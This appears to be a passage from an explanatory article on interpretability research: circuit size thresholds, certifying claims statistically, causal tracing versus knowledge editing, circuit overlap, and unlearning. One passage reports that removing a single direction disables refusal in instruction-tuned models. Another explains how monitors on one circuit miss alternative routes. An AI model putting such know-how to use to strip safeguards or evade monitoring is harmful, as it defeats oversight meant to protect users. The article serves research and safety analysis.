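They first calculated these sizes exactly by trying every set of units. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but with τ = 0.9 the number of units needed was two for ten of the networks, three for nineteen and four for one.

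For IOI, He and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project, which share one training recipe and differ only in their random seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them. The models were between 98.9 and 99.8% accurate.

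| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at τ = 0.90 | Size at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At τ = 0.90, OpenAI's model needs three heads and the Stanford models need two. This difference may come from the training data or recipe as well as the seed. At τ = 0.95, three of the Stanford models need two heads and the other two need three, which shows the effect of the seed alone.

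Size jumps because it is a whole number that depends on whether some set clears a threshold. The best pair for seed 343 succeeds 90.5% of the time, just above the 90% threshold, so the size is 2. Raising the threshold to 91% would increase the sizes for seeds 49 and 343 from 2 to 3, and GPT-2 small's from 3 to 4, without any change to the models. A slight change in the weights can have the same effect at a fixed threshold.

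This also happened during training. He and colleagues followed one of the Stanford models over the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. The size of its circuit at τ = 0.95 went from 2 heads to 3 and back to 2, while the model's accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2%. Someone comparing two of these checkpoints might have concluded that the computation had spread out or become more concentrated, when the best pair's score had only crossed the threshold. The searches used the 14 heads that mattered most at the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint might also have had a sufficient pair among other heads.

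### What "at most k heads" claims

The claim that at most three heads suffice at τ = 0.9 means that swapping at least one set of three or fewer heads at the last token changes the answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs of this kind. Finding one such set proves the claim, but a smaller set or a different set of the same size may also work, and other heads may also help produce the answer.

The result also does not mean that three heads could do the task alone, since the swap leaves the rest of the model running. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of the four S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Swapping them changes the answer, but the model still needs earlier and later heads from that circuit to produce an answer.

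In the twelve-head relay, a clearer case, swapping the output of any one head changes everything that follows, so the relay's size by this definition is 1, even though the computation runs through all twelve layers. M(τ) measures the width of a computation's narrowest point, which is useful for controlling the answer but doesn't show where the model computes it.

The same caution applies to their result on refusals. Five instruction-tuned models refused between 65 and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced this to at most 1.4%. Refusal in these models therefore depends on that direction, but the models may still use many parts to recognise a harmful request.

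### Certifying the claim from a limited number of tests

In larger models, He and colleagues couldn't try every set, so they had to establish each claim from a sample of prompts. The best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so measuring many sets on the same prompts and checking whether the best one clears the threshold can lead to a false claim. When the true best rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly asserted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

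Their alternative tests one random prompt pair after another and updates the evidence for the claim after each. It asserts the claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a false claim at or below α, which they set to 5%. The number of tests depends mostly on the gap between the set's success rate μ and the threshold. No valid method that is sure to assert a true claim can need fewer, on average, than

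ln(1/α) / D, where D = μ · ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of τ = 0.9, seed 81's success rate of 0.975 gives a minimum of about 70 tests, and the method took a median of 391. GPT-2 small's rate of 0.905 gives a minimum of about 21,000, and the method took a median of 93,916. The number of tests depends on how close the best set's success rate is to the threshold, so a claim about three heads can take far more or far fewer tests to establish than a claim about two.

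He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, multiple-choice questions and recalling capital cities. Before starting, they wrote down each claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of tests. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and every certified set also cleared its threshold on separate prompts. The number of tests fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

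This is strong evidence that the procedure works, but the 220 claims come from only 16 combinations of model and task, each with seven thresholds and two values of k, so they don't represent 220 separate circuits. For example, if three heads suffice, the claim that at most four are needed is automatically true. He and colleagues also chose claims that a pilot experiment had suggested were true, so the high success rate doesn't show that small sets are common.

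To establish an exact size, they also had to show that no smaller set would work. Ruling out every single head took about a thousand tests per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. They certified the exact size at τ = 0.9 in six of the 16 combinations. For capital cities, the size was three heads in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and two in the model with 1.5 billion. For IOI in the largest model, they could show only that the size was between two and seven.

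### A worked protocol for a 12-edge circuit

Suppose a search in a 12-layer model finds a 12-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement, with four attention heads and two MLP blocks in layers 5 and 6. The full model has a logit difference of 4.0. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit leaves a difference of 3.7, and mean-ablating the whole model leaves 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.93. A researcher claims that the model works out the verb's number in these two layers.

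Before running any test, the researcher finalises the circuit, writes down which value each edge should carry, and decides what would count as failure. The tests then use prompts that were not used to find the circuit. The table gives hypothetical results that would support or count against the claim.

| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1,000 random 12-edge circuits that connect the input to the logits | The best has a faithfulness of 0.10 | Fifty of them reach 0.90 |
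| Remove the 12 edges from the full model | The logit difference falls to 0.2 | It stays at 3.5 |
| Remove each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 edges from both circuit and model | The largest gap in logit difference is 0.4 | One subset gives a gap of 2.5 |
| Run the circuit with random excluded parts left on | The logit difference stays between 3.3 and 4.3 | It often falls below 1 |
| Use new sentence types, then interchange and zero ablation | Faithfulness stays above 0.85 | It is 0.90 on familiar sentences and 0.30 on new ones |
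| Swap the value said to mean "the subject is plural" | The verb changes in 95% of cases, but in only 2% when both subjects are singular | It changes in 55% of cases, or equally often in both tests |
| Use 100 prompts the model gets wrong and 900 it gets right | The circuit is wrong on 85 of the 100 and right on 880 of the 900 | It is wrong on only five of the 100 |
| Repeat the search on 100 resamples of the original prompts | The same four heads return in at least 95 searches | Each head returns in about half of them |

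For the third test, the researcher should use one half of the new prompts to find the worst subset and the other half to measure its gap. Otherwise, noise will make the largest of the 4,096 gaps look worse than it is.

The failures have different consequences. If the logit difference stays at 3.5 without the circuit, the claim of concentration is false, because the model can compute the verb's number almost as well elsewhere. The 12 edges may still be one of the ways it does this. If the circuit fails only on new sentence types, the claim may still hold for the original type. If the circuit makes almost none of the model's mistakes, it probably uses a different method, so its size is weak evidence about the model's own computation.

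Failing only the last test is less serious. The circuit has passed on new prompts, so the search may be returning one of several sets of parts that do the same job. The researcher should give up the claim that these particular heads are special, but could still defend the claim about layers 5 and 6 if the replacements are also in those layers.

None of these tests measures how widely a circuit is spread across layers, so a 12-edge circuit running from layer 0 to layer 11, like the relay, could pass them all.

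## What mistakes follow from reading too much into circuit size?

Even a small circuit that passes the tests above can mislead people who want to use it. An engineer might edit the model at the layers the circuit occupies, or delete the circuit to remove a behaviour. A scientist might compare its size with that of another task's circuit. All of these uses require further evidence.

### Changing a fact where the model recalls it

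Researchers have studied the link between location and editing most closely for facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves its activations.
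2. The model reads the same prompt with random noise added to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", so it usually loses the answer.
3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores a saved activation at one layer and token.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the third run recovers:

effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the normal run, 0.001 in the noisy run and 0.462 after restoration, the effect is 0.5.

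Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that these blocks were where the recall happened.

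Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J got right, edited each one with ROME at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the fact's tracing effect at that layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

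Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, layer choice explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

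Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which may be why an edit can work at a layer that did not store the fact. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 18 each add 1 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", so the logit for "Seattle" is higher by 3. An edit then makes the block in layer 6 shift the difference by 5 towards "Paris". The logit for "Paris" is now higher by 2, although layer 6 held nothing about the fact before the edit and layers 16 to 18 still contribute 3 towards "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer.

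They still see value in causal tracing, because it helped show that MLP blocks matter at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where to change it.

### Does tracing help to choose a layer?

Newer studies mostly support Hase and colleagues, although they find that tracing is better than nothing. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts from five datasets in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They tried every layer for every fact, then compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it was small in most of the others. The largest gaps were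 on a set of biographies, where one fixed layer in Gemma reached an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the best layer per fact. The comparison also favours the best layer per fact, because that layer is chosen after seeing every result.

The good layers varied between models but much less between datasets. Datta and colleagues therefore looked for a cheap way to find them, and scored each layer by

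score(L) = sum over facts of [ gradient for the old answer at L · gradient for the new answer at L ]

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In GPT-2 XL, editing at the highest-scoring layer gave an overall result about 2% better than editing at the layer chosen by tracing. The advantage was greater in Gemma, where accuracy on new facts rose by up to 19%. Tracing, in turn, did better than picking layers at random. In LLaMA2, however, random layers were already nearly as accurate as the gradient-chosen one on one dataset, at 0.958 against 0.963.

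Agreement between several localisation methods doesn't settle where to edit either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing, gradients and ablation agreed on where each model recalls facts. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where the tracing effect was low.

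The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few cases, but they illustrate the risk of choosing a single layer based on one prompt.

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in the editing method *Moir* (2026). Tracing is a reasonable way to narrow the search if they also try edits in other layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison for Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers and 95.2% in the traced layers. The traced layers had a clearer lead on a finer test of whether the edit generalised,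 scoring 75.0 against 70.9.

### Comparing abilities by the size or overlap of their circuits

Neuroscientists have identified brain regions that respond to language but not to mathematics or reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looks for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It uses five formal tasks, which test the form of language (including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented nouns), and five functional tasks, which test what people use language for (including IOI, tracking objects in boxes and naming capital cities).

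For each task and model, they ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and took the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then measured the overlap between circuits, again as a share of the combined edges, and cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's behaviour another task's circuit recovers.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
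| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal tasks hardly form a group when measured by circuit overlap, but they do when measured by cross-task faithfulness, and a clustering analysis separated all of them from the functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it gives more weight to edges with large effects. But a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of another formal task's behaviour (the median is 0.11), so the evidence for a shared language mechanism is modest.

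A difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap. The agreement circuits contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and those for questions about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be 0.71 / 3.00, or 0.24. Hanna and colleagues also measured the share of one circuit that another contains, and found that size dominated this measure too, with large circuits containing much of the small ones whatever the tasks.

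A low overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would overlap by about 0.01, so 0.11 is well above chance. The overlap between repeated searches for the same task gives an upper baseline, which can itself be low, as it was for the IOI searches in GPT-2 small.

The sizes are hard to compare because the tasks had different metrics. Hanna and colleagues measured a difference in probability for agreement and a difference in logits for coloured objects. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 6, which becomes −6 when everything is ablated, and a circuit has a logit difference of 3. Measured in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 6) / 12 = 0.75, which is below the 0.85 threshold. The corresponding probability differences are 0.995, −0.995 and 0.905, which give a faithfulness of 0.95, so the same circuit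 passes. A search that uses probabilities could therefore stop at a smaller size.

Hanna and colleagues warn that a threshold other than 0.85 could change their results. They also note that a circuit may do well on another task because it leaves out parts that work against the answer. The 0.85 criterion tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, although they describe circuits as necessary and sufficient.

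The edges that belonged to every circuit, even the smallest, mostly connected MLP blocks and ran through the whole depth of the models.

### Removing a small circuit may leave the knowledge behind

In the Space Needle example, the edit changed the model's answer but left the old fact in layers 16 to 18. That may be enough to correct an error, but it isn't enough to remove private or dangerous information, which is the aim of a field called unlearning.

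It is hard to test whether unlearning reaches the right weights, because researchers usually don't know which weights store a fact. If unlearning fails at the weights a localisation method picked, either location doesn't matter or the method picked the wrong weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by deciding in advance which weights would store the facts. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They chose three groups for the models to forget and three to keep.

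Boglioni and colleagues then tried three published unlearning methods and measured how well each one targeted the weights that store the unwanted details. The score is the chance that a random one of these weights shows more sign of unlearning than a random other weight, so 0.5 means no targeting. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method for which they had specified the weights to change.

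To check whether the details were really gone, the researchers briefly trained the models on other people's details, then asked up to 200 times about the people the models were meant to have forgotten. The models again produced many of the email addresses after two of the published methods, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the method that used the known location.

This suggests that location matters for lasting removal even if it matters little for changing an answer. However, the informed method and SimNPO differed in training objective as well as location. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well despite its poor targeting. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places.

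*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) disputes the view that localisation is no use for editing, and offers an explanation of why it matters which components are edited. Some components look up a fact, and later ones turn it into an answer in the required format. Methods that pick the components with the strongest direct effect on the logits tend to find the later ones. If an edit changes only those, the model can still retrieve the fact by a different mechanism when a question is in another format, and further training can repair the original mechanism. Edits to the components that look up the fact were more robust. A circuit search that selects for strong effects on one type of prompt could easily lead an engineer to edit the less useful components.

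Deleting the right parts can also remove knowledge the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. The damage from removing a circuit therefore depends on what else uses its parts, which an edge count doesn't measure.

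### Watching a small circuit

Instead of removing a circuit, someone might monitor it and raise an alarm when it becomes active. Other routes to the same behaviour affect monitoring and removal differently. Suppose circuit A can produce an unwanted behaviour, and so can a second route, B, that nobody has found.

| When the routes are active | Effect of removing A | Effect of watching A |
|---|---|---|
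| Both, whenever the behaviour occurs | The behaviour continues | The monitor detects every case |
| B only when A fails | The behaviour continues through B | The monitor detects every case until something disables A |
| A on some prompts, B on others | The behaviour stops only on A's prompts | The monitor misses B's prompts |

A monitor can be useful even if the removal test fails, but catching every case doesn't show that removing A would work. The last row is the most worrying for safety, because tests on familiar prompts may never activate B. If 98% of the test cases use A, the monitor will look excellent, but a user who finds the kind of prompt in the other 2% can avoid it every time. False alarms need a separate test, since A may be active during harmless tasks.

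The refusal direction that He and colleagues removed is an effective control, but a monitor on it might miss some harmful requests, because a model might fail to refuse precisely when it hasn't activated the direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

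### The case for small circuits

Small circuits are still a sensible practical aim, because a researcher can test every subset of their edges, as Senthil Kumar did. A circuit with 300 edges has about 2 × 10^90 subsets, so the researcher would have to rely on an attribution method or a sample.

A circuit can be useful without being unique, as Méloux and colleagues accept. If several layers are equally good places to correct a fact, an engineer needs only one of them. The model's other routes to the same behaviour matter when someone claims that deleting the circuit will remove the ability.

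When removing sensitive information matters, developers can try to confine it to chosen weights or modules during training, as Boglioni and colleagues suggest, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

### What to report beside a size

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. High faithfulness shows what happened when an experimenter intervened. To conclude that the circuit is the model's mechanism, a reader also has to assume, for example, that the circuit includes every route that matters, that the intervention hasn't activated a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, and ask each paper to do five things:

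1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

In an audit of ten well-known papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section of this kind. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu present the audits as support for their proposal, not as an estimate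 of how common the problem is.

Lin and Liu's main example is also somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues, who tested whether their IOI circuit was complete, reported its worst failure and described its backup heads. Their paper shows that authors can follow much of the advice without a special section. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests are substantive.

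Much of this advice about circuit size is to report a few details, which fit in a short table. The example here is the agreement circuit of Hanna and colleagues, which contains an average of 0.71% of a model's edges.

| Report | In this example | Why the size depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Edges between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the logits | When they counted whole components, circuits averaged about 25% of the model |
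| Ablation | Activations from a prompt whose subject has the opposite number | Everything the two prompts share stays available outside the circuit |
| Threshold and metric | At least 0.85 of a difference in probability | A difference in logits could require more edges |
| Data | 500 examples of one task | Other sentence types may need other edges |
| Rivals tried | Should include other search methods, repeated searches and random circuits of equal size | A different circuit may be smaller or equally good |

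The last row is the easiest to leave out, because a failed or alternative search rarely seems part of the result. But if a second circuit reaches the same threshold with few of the same edges, authors need further evidence to claim that the model computes agreement in the first circuit's edges.
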